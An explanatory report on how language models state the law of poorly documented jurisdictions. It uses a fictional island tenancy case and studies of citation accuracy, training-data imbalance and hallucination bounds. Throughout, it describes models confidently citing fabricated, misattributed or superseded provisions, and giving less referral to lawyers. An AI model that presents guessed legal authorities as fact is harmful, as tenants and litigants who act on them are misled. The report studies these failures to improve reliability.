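# How a Model Should Answer Questions About Law in Jurisdictions It Barely Knows

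## What does it mean for a model to barely know a country's law?

Large language models are the computer programs that generate the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People in many countries now ask these chatbots about evictions, dismissals, divorces and debts. The models learned from text, and some countries have put far more legal text online than others. A model may have learned from thousands of pages about tenancy in California but, for a small island state, from one old copy of the housing act or nothing at all. It can still answer tenancy questions about both places in the same tone.

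A *jurisdiction* is a territory with its own law, such as a country, state, province or city. A *low-resource jurisdiction* is one whose law appears rarely in the text that developers train models on. This differs from a *low-resource language*, which has little digital text, however many people speak it. Colombian law, for example, is in Spanish, which has an enormous amount of text online. Yet Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that almost all the evidence on how reliably models state the law concerns American law in English.

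Saint Alder is a fictional island state of 90,000 people, once a British colony. Its statutes are in English, though most people speak a creole at home. A tenant there moved out five weeks ago and has not got the deposit back. The tenant asks a chatbot how long the landlord may keep the money, and which section of which act contains the rule. The answer is 21 days, under section 34(2) of the Residential Tenancies Act 2011. The limit was 30 days until an amendment in 2022.

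### Why law is local

A legislature makes rules for its own territory, so a person's rights change at national borders and often at internal ones. Some norms, such as the ban on violent crime, hold nearly everywhere, but *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) points out that their form varies, often down to the province or county. If someone in Sydney loses a job, the Fair Work Act 2009 applies, as it does across Australia, but their lease falls under the Residential Tenancies Act 2010, which applies only in the state of New South Wales.

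Most law comes as statutes, regulations or case law. A statute is a law that a parliament or other legislature passes. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a minister or agency makes under a power in a statute. Regulations often set the form and fee for a tribunal claim. Case law is the body of judgments in which courts decide disputes and interpret statutes, regulations and other legal texts. These are all *primary sources*, as are constitutions and the official gazettes in which many states publish new law. A law firm's web page about deposits is not a primary source, even if it is accurate.

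How much court judgments count depends on the legal family. In common-law systems, including those of England, Australia, most of the United States and most former British colonies, a higher court's ruling binds lower courts in later cases. In civil-law systems, such as those of France, Germany and Colombia, courts start from a comprehensive code, and their judgments mainly interpret it. Many countries mix the two, or add religious or customary law.

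For an ordinary person's question, the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Curran and colleagues gave 100 everyday legal problems to three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. Although all three cities have common-law systems, 88.5% of the answers cited a statute, code or set of regulations, and only 1.4% cited a judgment. A lawyer might have cited different sources, but these figures suggest that such users mostly receive written provisions.

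A *provision* is a numbered unit of a statute or regulation, such as a section or article. The *authority* for a legal statement is the provision or judgment cited to support it. The Saint Alder tenant will put the section number in a letter, and the landlord or a tribunal clerk will look it up. If that section is about pets, the letter loses most of its force, even if the 21 days were right. The number and the rule must also be current, because legislatures amend, renumber and repeal provisions, and an answer of 30 days, which would have been correct in 2021, is now out of date.

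Curran and colleagues found a similar error in a real answer. Their Los Angeles tenant was still waiting for a deposit after 45 days. The model gave the correct period, 21 days, but cited section 1950.5(g)(1) of the California Civil Code instead of (h)(1). The lawyers checking the answer marked this as a minor error. They give no cause, but renumbering can cause this kind of error, because when a legislature inserts a subsection, every later one moves down a letter.

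### What a model can state without looking anything up

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function that maps text to text. Given a prompt, the model produces a probable sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training runs the model over vast amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from those parameters alone, without searching or reading a document. With *retrieval*, software fetches documents when a question is asked, and the model answers from them.

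A model retains a rule that thousands of web pages repeat much better than one that appears on a single scanned page, which it may not retain at all. But it answers questions about both rules the same way, by predicting likely words rather than looking up the statute. After the word "section", some number is always the most probable, and for Saint Alder that number could come from the English or New Zealand act. The model will print it unless training has also taught it to stop at that point.

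Here, a *hallucination* is a statement by a model that does not match the actual law. Hallucinated citations take two forms. A *fabricated authority* does not exist, such as section 212 of an act with 60 sections. A *misattributed authority* is real but does not support the statement. Curran and colleagues give an example of misattribution involving a Sydney defendant who flees before the final court date. The model cited section 176(1) of a real New South Wales act as the source of a court's power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about offenders who go to the Supreme Court to contest the revocation of a parole or correction order.

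Some error of this kind may be unavoidable. Dahl and colleagues cite a result by Kalai and Vempala that any model that gives every possible token some probability must sometimes hallucinate. So it matters a good deal whether a model can distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses.

*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. The model may express it in words ("I am fairly sure") or as a number, or it may keep it internal. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. Suppose a model gets three in ten of Saint Alder's section numbers right and attaches 30% confidence to each. It is perfectly calibrated but a poor guide to the act, and its low confidence gives the user a reason to look the number up.

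*Abstention* means declining to give an answer, or part of one, because it is too uncertain. For example, a model might explain how deposits usually work but state that it cannot give the relevant section of the statute. A model's *coverage* is the share of questions it answers. If a model raises its coverage by answering when it is less sure, more of its answers will tend to be wrong.

### How unevenly legal text is spread

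The developers of the leading commercial models do not share their training data, so outsiders cannot count how much Colombian or Samoan law it contains. The nearest substitute is *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of 689 gigabytes of legal text in 24 languages. English makes up over half the words. The detailed word counts, which total about 108 billion, break down as follows.

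| Part of the collection | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law, an older collection (99% from the US, the rest from Canada and the EU) | 43.4 billion | 40% |
| Web pages containing legal citations | 28.6 billion | 26% |
| National collections from 15 countries | 24.2 billion | 22% |
| European Union law | 12.1 billion | 11% |

The national collections are lopsided too. Brazilian court judgments account for 12.6 billion of the 24.2 billion words, and the rest come from fourteen European countries. Hungary's national collection has 265 million words, about one for every 160 in the Pile of Law. No country in Africa, Asia or the Pacific has a collection of its own.

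That last absence is weak evidence, because Niklaus and colleagues worked with the languages of the EU, included suitable sources as they found them, and do not claim completeness. LexFiles, an English-language collection from the same year, does include India. The figures show which law is easy to download in bulk, and a developer's own data is probably skewed toward the same law.

General web text does little to fill the gap because so little of it is law. Niklaus and colleagues searched mC4, a huge multilingual copy of the web, for strings such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8" and found legal content on about one page in a thousand. This search would miss pages that discuss a rule without citing it, but even several times that share would be small.

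For some places, the text of the law may not be online to collect. Much of the Pacific depends on a free website, the University of the South Pacific School of Law's *Pacific Islands Legal Information Institute* (2001), or PacLII. A library catalogue entry for the site lists judgments of the High Court of American Samoa, a US territory, for only nine scattered years between 1977 and 2014, and a 2016 version of the territory's code. Anyone relying on that version would miss every later amendment. The entry lists five years of judgments for the Supreme Court of the Northern Mariana Islands. It describes only PacLII's collection, so other websites may hold what is missing. A shortage of money and staff is part of the problem. PacLII has suspended direct access to its database of Pacific treaties for lack of capacity.

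Jurisdictions with little legal text also tend to get little testing. Manrique and colleagues refer to a review of 41 legal benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from 2018 to 2026. Six came from Latin America, all from Brazil, and none tested legal question-answering in Spanish, the language of eighteen civil-law countries in the region. Most measurements outside the big legal systems come from middle-sized ones such as Colombia, Taiwan and New South Wales. Models make more errors about the law in Sydney than about the law in Los Angeles. It is reasonable to expect worse for a place like Saint Alder, but that is an inference from larger places.

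### Three kinds of knowledge about one country

"Barely knows" can describe quite different states. For example, a model may know a country's legal family and its general principles. From Saint Alder's colonial history, it can infer that the country has a common-law system, that the landlord holds the deposit as security, and that an act probably sets a deadline for returning it. It can get all of this right by analogy with similar places, without having processed any of Saint Alder's law.

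To know that a particular statute exists, such as the Residential Tenancies Act 2011, a model needs training data that mentions it, though a newspaper report would be enough. Knowing the exact wording and number of a provision is harder. The training data must include the text of section 34(2) itself, probably many times, and in the version after the 2022 amendment.

Manrique and colleagues build similar distinctions into their test of Colombian law. Among the short-answer questions, they rate those about whether a norm exists as low in complexity, and those about its literal text or when it was valid as one level higher. They adapted this scheme from Dahl and colleagues, whose most basic question was whether a named court case was real. The levels reflect how demanding the designers judged each task to be, so they do not by themselves show that models fail more often at higher levels.

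A model can write a complete-looking answer from general principles alone. For example, "In Saint Alder, the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days under section 12 of the Landlord and Tenant Act" sounds plausible for a former British colony. The model can reasonably infer that a deadline exists, but it is guessing the act and the section number, and readers can't tell from the sentence which parts are guesses.

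### Who asks, and who can check the answer

The best survey evidence on public use comes from the United Kingdom, in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* by the legal charity JUSTICE. JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it, and among those aged 18 to 24 the figure was 26%. Housing problems were prominent in the chats that people shared. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes an example similar to the Saint Alder question: "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit".

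People who bring legal questions to chatbots mostly want advice on their own situation. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) used a language model to sort 1,367 English-language chatbot conversations with legal content. In 52% of them, the user mainly asked about their own rights and options. In another 21%, the user mainly wanted information or an explanation. They deliberately chose conversations rich in legal content, so these figures do not show how common legal questions are.

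Evidence from smaller countries is thin. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harašta, 2025) analyses questions from a Czech experiment, run from May to July 2023, in which members of the public put their legal problems to GPT-4 through the advice organisation Frank Bold. In May 2025, HiiL, a justice organisation based in The Hague, surveyed 56 legal aid organisations across four continents and found that 68% used ChatGPT. The sample was not representative, and it covered advisers, not the people they advise.

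British figures suggest that most chatbot users may be checking the answers they get, since only 6% relied on AI alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else, but they were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, around 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional support.

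Accounts from Reddit, a discussion website, suggest less checking. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 posts by people who had acted on a chatbot's legal advice. Most of the posts mention no checking, though their writers may have checked without saying so. Owens and colleagues conclude that people acted because the advice read like a lawyer's and was reassuring. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a person can discuss a dispute with family and a helpline without ever reading the relevant section of the act.

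How plausible an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In 2026, Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models without web access on Colombian law and scored their free-text answers separately for relevance and correctness. Higher relevance scores tended to go with lower correctness scores, with a rank correlation of −0.46.

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models from 2023 to 2026 through scenarios from American court cases. They found that newer models gave more legal advice and less often referred users to a lawyer, who could check it. They also note that lay people lack the research skills to verify an answer, and that some use a second chatbot to check the first. For Saint Alder, a second chatbot would be weak protection, because both may have learned from the same few pages or filled the gap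 with the same neighbouring country's law.

Refusing every such question would keep false section numbers out of tenants' letters, but it would also withhold much true and useful information. The Los Angeles answer cited the wrong subsection but gave the right number of days, which was what the tenant most needed to know after waiting 45 days.

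## How much less accurate are answers about poorly documented law, and why?

Curran and colleagues found that the same model states the law less accurately in some places than in others, even among large, rich, English-speaking cities. They checked 900 answers by hand, including the Los Angeles answer that gave the right deadline but the wrong subsection. Across their three models from late 2024, 45% of answers for Los Angeles contained an error, compared with 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

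### The same problem in three cities

To compare a model's knowledge of different legal systems, Curran and colleagues used *functionalism*, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how different legal systems solve it. For example, a tenant whose deposit is returned late has the same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They decided against taking a statute from each system and asking about its sections, because statutes differ in length, subject and purpose, and a deposit rule that is in a tenancy act in one place may be in a general civil code elsewhere. A low score on one statute could also simply mean that it is a harder text.

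The 100 problems came from posts on Reddit's legal advice forum, with 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The researchers cut each post to one or two neutral sentences and a question, and removed words such as "DMV" that would reveal where the writer lived. The problems may still suit American law a little better because the forum is largely American.

For each problem and city, a model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision behind the answer and summarise that provision. It did this ten times, and the researchers kept the most frequent reply. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then looked up the provision and compared it with the summary. An inaccurate summary counted as a minor error if it was right in most essential respects and a major error if it was not. The two lawyers both labelled 201 of the answers, and their agreement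 was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The error rates measure how often a summary fails to match the provision it cites, not how often the advice is bad, since the Los Angeles deposit answer counts as an error.

Major errors rose from 72 in 300 answers for Los Angeles to 138 in 300 for Sydney, while minor errors fell from 64 to 45.

The published error rates also make one model look more accurate than it was. The prompt let a model reply that no written law applied, and Curran and colleagues included such replies in the total but didn't count them as errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 75 of the 86 such replies. Excluding them raises its error rate for Sydney from 63% to 83%, and the rates for the three models together become 50% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 68% for Sydney.

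A breakdown by topic shows where the gap comes from. Each figure is the share of 75 answers that contained an error.

| Topic | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

The models did as well on employment questions for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Australian employment law is mostly federal, whereas tenancy law and most criminal law belong to the states. Errors appeared in 39.4% of the 33 answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. The city, language and models were the same, but the Residential Tenancies Act covers only the 8 million people of New South Wales, so far fewer people have reason to write about it than about a national act.

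This is suggestive, but the numbers are small. Housing was the least accurate topic in all three cities, so some of the contrast must come from the topic. But topic alone can't explain why housing errors were 24 points more common for Sydney than for Los Angeles.

Curran and colleagues did not set out to establish a cause, and something other than the amount of text might explain their results. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California gathers most everyday law into a few large codes, so a model has fewer laws to choose from, which may have made answers about Los Angeles more accurate. But if the number of laws explained all the differences, answers about London would have been less accurate than answers about Sydney, and they were more accurate.

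A later test found a much wider gap between two laws on the same subject. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (July 2026) tested three models on the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. When asked which article contained a rule, Nemotron-3-Super, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 94–100% of the time for the GDPR and 6.5–40% of the time for the Saudi law. On the Saudi questions, 60–77% of replies cited a wrong article, which might be a real article on something else, a repealed one or one that never existed. The test was small, with 372 scored responses, and none of the three models was among the strongest of its time, but it measured accuracy on law directly.

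### Missing knowledge or weak language?

A gap like the Saudi one could arise because the model never learned the article number, or because it learned the number but handles the language badly. The remedies differ, because more training in the language won't help a model that was never trained on the act.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate these sources. Speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about population and health, such as the national fertility rate, and took the answers from official statistics. They put each question into English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and asked it about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, which gives 15 combinations of language and country. A model that has learned a figure but handles Yorùbá poorly will do well in English and badly in Yorùbá, while a model that hasn't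 learned the figure will do badly in every language.

The test covered six large models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large 3) and two small ones adapted to Nigerian languages (N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1). The table shows the average share of correct answers across all eight, by country and question language.

| Country asked about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
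|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, models are about 30 points less accurate on facts about Nigeria than on facts about the UK or the US. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowers accuracy by 9 points on Nigerian facts and by 22 to 24 points on British and American facts. The drop is larger for British and American facts because the models know more of them to begin with.

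Models varied widely around those averages. When the questions about Britain and America were in Nigerian languages, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept almost all of their accuracy, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of theirs. So language now barely affects the strongest models' accuracy on well-documented facts, but they still know much less about Nigeria. In English, the three best models got 66–79% of the British and American statistics right and only 28–29% of the Nigerian ones.

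Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether models had learned the Nigerian figures but could not express them in the local language. They kept the questions in the local languages and asked for answers in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. They conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá has not learned it.

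The language of the question explains some of the errors. The models got about 13% right when the question was in Yorùbá and the answer in English, but 20% when both were in English, so they must have contained a few facts that they could retrieve only when the question was in English. But most of the problem is missing knowledge, since 80% of the answers were wrong even when everything was in English.

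The N-ATLaS results are consistent with this. Its developers trained the model on about 200,000 Igbo examples, and human raters judged its Igbo better than its Yorùbá. It still got only 6% of the Nigerian questions right in Igbo, compared with 8% in Yorùbá. The model is small, so this doesn't show how the same training would affect a large one.

The models scored less than 3 points lower in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, than in English on Nigerian facts, and 4 to 6 points lower on British and American ones. If Saint Alder's creole is also English-based, a tenant who writes in it probably loses little accuracy. The tenant's main problem is that the model may not have learned the act.

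### Which legal facts resemble statistics?

*NaijaFacts* tests statistics, not law, and how far its results apply to law depends on the kind of legal fact. In an extension of the test, Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about the culture, politics and statistics of all 54 African countries. It got 95.8% of the culture questions right, 97.7% of the politics questions and 26.0% of the statistics questions. A test of only capitals, leaders and landmarks would have made the model look very accurate about Africa.

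Some legal facts are like those political facts. Newspapers and encyclopedias often mention whether a country has a common-law system, what its highest court is called and whether it keeps the death penalty. A strong model probably knows these even for a small state. Section numbers, filing fees, income limits for legal aid and the number of days for an appeal are more like the statistics. They are exact values that few texts state, and an amendment can change them. The results for article numbers in the Saudi test fit this comparison.

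The name of an act lies somewhere between the two. As a rough parallel, eleven of the Nigerian questions asked about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and the models got 59.8% of those right. They got only 8.6% right on figures from the country's 2024 health survey. A model could likewise correctly name Saint Alder's Residential Tenancies Act but be unable to describe what section 34(2) contains.

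Official statistics are an imperfect comparison for law. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models miss these statistics because the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose, but they did not test this. Statutes are prose, and lawyers, judges and landlords quote section numbers in ordinary sentences, so a frequently used provision should be easier to learn than a fertility rate. This advantage is smaller in a country whose gazette exists only as scans and whose courts publish few judgments.

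Legal facts also differ in how easy they are to guess. Legislatures tend to choose deadlines of 7, 14, 21, 28 or 30 days, so a model with no information about Saint Alder might guess 21 days correctly. It is much less likely to guess the right section of a 60-section act. This is one reason to treat the two parts of the tenant's question separately.

*NaijaFacts* found that models did equally well on British and American statistics, but in their study of three cities, Curran and colleagues counted 136 errors in 300 answers for Los Angeles and 164 for London. The models in the two studies are almost two years apart, which may explain part of the difference. It may also matter that California's law is unusually concentrated and that American law makes up an especially large share of the legal text online. Or perhaps extra text stops helping once a fact is common enough, and British statistics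 have passed that point while the details of English housing law have not. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Afolabi and colleagues go further and argue that online prominence cannot explain the Nigerian deficit, because the US is far more prominent online than the UK yet has no advantage. This rules out a simple effect of how much people write about a country overall. But the number of documents that state the particular fact in the question could still matter, an effect researchers had already measured in 2022.

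### How recall depends on repetition

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose training data were public. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they used software to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. They then compared these counts with the models' answers. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both items and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

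Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, where the models did worst. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the data. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and about as badly as the first on questions that had only ever had a few. This is good evidence that repetition in the training data causes recall, even though the counting was crude. In a hand check, only about 60% of the matched documents contained anything relevant.

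They also asked whether more data would solve the problem. Five large text collections, built independently, had nearly the same common and rare facts, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Collecting more web text would therefore mostly add pages about well-documented places such as California, which would do little for small jurisdictions. They estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer the rare questions well. That figure extrapolates from 2022 models and isn't a reliable guide to current ones, which have improved for reasons besides size. But even the best 2026 models are still less accurate on rare facts, as their *NaijaFacts* scores show.

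A similar pattern appears inside a single legal system. Dahl and colleagues asked 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases, more on appeals court cases and the most on cases from the district courts, which are the trial courts. Part of this difference comes from the questions themselves. One task was to name the court that decided a case, which is trivial for Supreme Court cases but hard for district court cases, because there are 94 district courts.

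A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked its cases by how central they are in the network of citations between judgments. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply at around the most central tenth of cases. Errors were also more common on the oldest and newest cases. Commentators have had little time to write about new law, so a model may have learned Saint Alder's old 30-day limit and missed the 2022 amendment.

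The pattern is less consistent in the courts of appeals. Error rates ranged from about 68% to 76% across the regional circuits. The models did best on the circuits that include California and New York and worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Reputation among lawyers is only a proxy for how often a court's cases appeared in the training data, but this exception is still a reason not to predict a model's accuracy from how important a court or country seems.

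### Facts seen exactly once

These studies show that models recall rare facts badly, but they don't explain why a model states a wrong section number instead of leaving the number out. Some false statements may be unavoidable, but they could still be very rare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) estimates how common they have to be.

The argument concerns *base models*, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. It also concerns *arbitrary* facts, which can't be worked out from a rule the way the sum of 5 and 7 can. An example is the fact that a deposit rule is in section 34 rather than section 33.

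Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements that link a legal rule to its section number. Of these, 800 concern well-known rules that appear repeatedly, and the other 200 each concern a different rule that appears only once. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate uses the share of statements about rules seen only once to estimate how often new rules still turn up. It gives a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance that the next such statement will concern a rule that is not in the text.

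Kalai and Vempala call a model *calibrated* if it makes each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in real text. When a calibrated model writes its own statements, roughly one in five will therefore be about a rule it has never seen. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about the section number and each rule has one right number and dozens of wrong ones. That makes the overall error rate about 20%. The errors fall mainly on the unseen rules, and the count of rules seen once provides an estimate of how many unseen rules there are.

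Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For a base model, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of relevant statements in the training text, and s is the number of questions whose answer appears there exactly once, divided by N. W is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For example, the training text might contain 100 million statements about section numbers, 20 million of them about rules that appear once. If each rule has at least 200 plausible wrong numbers and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.015 − 0, so the model must get at least 17.5% of such questions wrong. Some calibrated model can provably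 achieve an error rate of about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

For the smallest jurisdictions, the same calculation gives a reasonable estimate of the error rate but doesn't guarantee a minimum. Suppose the text contains only 400 statements about Saint Alder's section numbers, 240 of them about rules that appear once. The Good–Turing estimate of the error rate is then around 60%. But with N at 400, the third term alone is about 3.5, so the lower bound on the error rate is far below zero.

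It also rests on assumptions that legal questions don't fully meet:

- **The facts are arbitrary.** Former colonies often copied British acts, section numbers included, so a model can sometimes infer a number it has never seen. It will go wrong where the local legislature changed the order.
- **The training text is true.** Real collections contain superseded versions of statutes, which should make errors more common than the formula implies.
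- **Questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text.** Tenants in Saint Alder ask about their own tenancy act far more often than the web mentions it, so their error rate should be higher than the average.

The argument also doesn't account for all the errors researchers have measured. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times. The Fair Work Act must be the subject of thousands of web pages, and 39.4% of the answers that cited it still contained an error. Limited capacity and outdated pages are plausible reasons.

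The bound applies only to base models. Before release, developers train a model further to make it useful and to reduce false statements, a stage called *post-training*. Kalai and colleagues note that it is easy to build a program that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move a model closer to this by teaching it to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise guess. The model would then no longer be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, since it would say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. Its stated confidence could still match its accuracy, which is the kind of calibration a tenant needs. The tenant would get fewer false section numbers, but would not get more correct ones, because this training does not teach the model any of Saint Alder's law.

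### What tests across more countries add

Asking models the same recall questions about the law of twenty or thirty countries of different sizes would resolve much of the remaining doubt. The study closest to this design, *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), tested nine models on identical tasks using court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. But the models classified decisions they were given, for instance by type of court, so the tasks tested reading rather than recall.

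Often the test did not even require much reading, because the answer was printed in the document. A simple keyword search, without a model, correctly sorted 96% of the Dutch decisions into judgments and advisory opinions, while always guessing the more common type would have scored 50%. When Ovcharov masked the words that gave away the answer, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%.

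Ovcharov's collection has 2.8 million Polish decisions and only 51,000 Lithuanian ones, yet seven of the models scored 73–99% on Lithuanian court types and 52–60% on Polish ones. The categories differ between the two countries, so the scores are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the amount of text from a country matters much less when a model has the document than when it relies on recall.

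A gap between countries can also come from a marking error. An earlier version of the study reported that models got between 0.3% and 74.8% of the Czech judgment types right, but the scoring program had been rejecting answers with Czech accents. After Ovcharov corrected the program, the range was 69.8–93.1%. Anyone who finds that models do badly on a small country's law should check the marking before blaming the training data.

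Tests of a single country's law can show which parts of it are hard for models, though they can't measure a gap between countries. *VLegal-Bench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on 10,450 questions and tasks about Vietnamese law. On multiple-choice questions about which article matches a concept or question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84%, GPT-4o 83%, and a model trained specially on Vietnamese law 88%. The best score for predicting which article applies to a short legal query was 44%. This second task is closer to what the tenant wants, and like the tenant's question, it comes without a list of options.

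The same test included 800 questions about how legal documents relate to one another, including which ones amend or repeal others. Every model scored below 28%. Llama 2 13B, an old and weak model that did badly on almost everything else, scored highest. If these questions had four options, as the published sample question does, the models did little or no better than guessing, which would score about 25%. Either none of them had learned the history of Vietnamese legislation or the questions do not measure that knowledge well. If the models had not learned it, they would be unreliable on whether a rule is still in force.

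None of the tests described here measures how accurately a model states the law of a country with fewer than a million people. Most of the countries tested are large or wealthy, and Vietnam has about 100 million people. *Benchmarking Vietnamese Legal Knowledge of Large Language Models*, a later account of the Vietnamese test, notes that legal benchmarks are still mostly in English and geared to common law, although most jurisdictions have civil-law systems. Small common-law states do not benefit from this bias, because the English tests are overwhelmingly about American law.

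The closest substitute is the 54-country extension of *NaijaFacts*, which is not about law. Claude Opus 5 got 29.4% of its questions about Seychelles right, the second-lowest score after Chad's 28.8%. Seychelles is an island state and former British colony with roughly 120,000 people, so it resembles Saint Alder more than Sydney does. But the model also scored just 31.2% on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has around a thousand times as many people, and 36.0% on Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa. Population is therefore a poor guide to how much a model knows about a country, and large countries can be just as badly documented as small ones.

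## What false law do models state, and where has it turned up?

The correct answer to the tenant's question about Saint Alder is 21 days, under section 34(2) of the Residential Tenancies Act 2011, which has 60 sections. Each row below shows a different kind of false answer, and each kind needs a different check.

| Kind of error | What a model might tell the tenant | Does the cited text exist? |
|---|---|---|
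| Fabricated authority | 21 days, under section 212 | No |
| Misattributed authority | The landlord may keep the deposit of anyone who had a pet, under section 12 | Yes, but section 12 does not say this |
| Wrong section number | 21 days, under section 43(2) | Yes, but it deals with another subject |
| Superseded text | 30 days, under section 34(2) | Only in the version before 2022 |
| Borrowed rule | The landlord had to put the deposit in a protection scheme, under the Housing Act 2004 | Yes, in England |

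A wrong section number is a mild form of misattribution because the rule itself is right. The Los Angeles deposit answer contained this error. A tenant with a copy of the act could still find the right section, but would find no section that supports a false rule.

American court filings contain examples of both fabrication and misattribution. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada who cited a nonexistent 1974 case, *Graham v. Nyquist*. In a Pennsylvania defamation case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that the plaintiff must show precisely what the defamatory statement was. *Blackwell* is a real judgment but contains no such rule.

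Superseded law has also turned up in court. In *Riverchase v. Paula Goldwyn*, a Kansas appeal decided in January 2026, a litigant without a lawyer relied on a judgment that a later court had overturned. Rules borrowed from another country's law are harder to document, because the answer names the right country and someone has to recognise that the rule is foreign.

### When does an authority support a claim?

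In each of these cases, the authority does not justify the model's claim. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that evaluators should therefore judge a legal claim by its *warrant*, meaning whether the authority offered for it justifies making it. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the user's jurisdiction and situation, be current, and have the status the model gives it. A model that presents a dissenting judge's opinion as the court's ruling, for instance, fails the last condition.

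Their main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong for this person. If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer and citation could have been right.

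Whether an authority warrants a claim therefore depends on the context, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. Someone who checks the claim only against the cited text will approve the 30-day answer, as well as rules borrowed from other jurisdictions. In a hypothetical example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a California trial court's order is offered as binding law in a housing dispute in British Columbia. The order might say exactly what the model reports.

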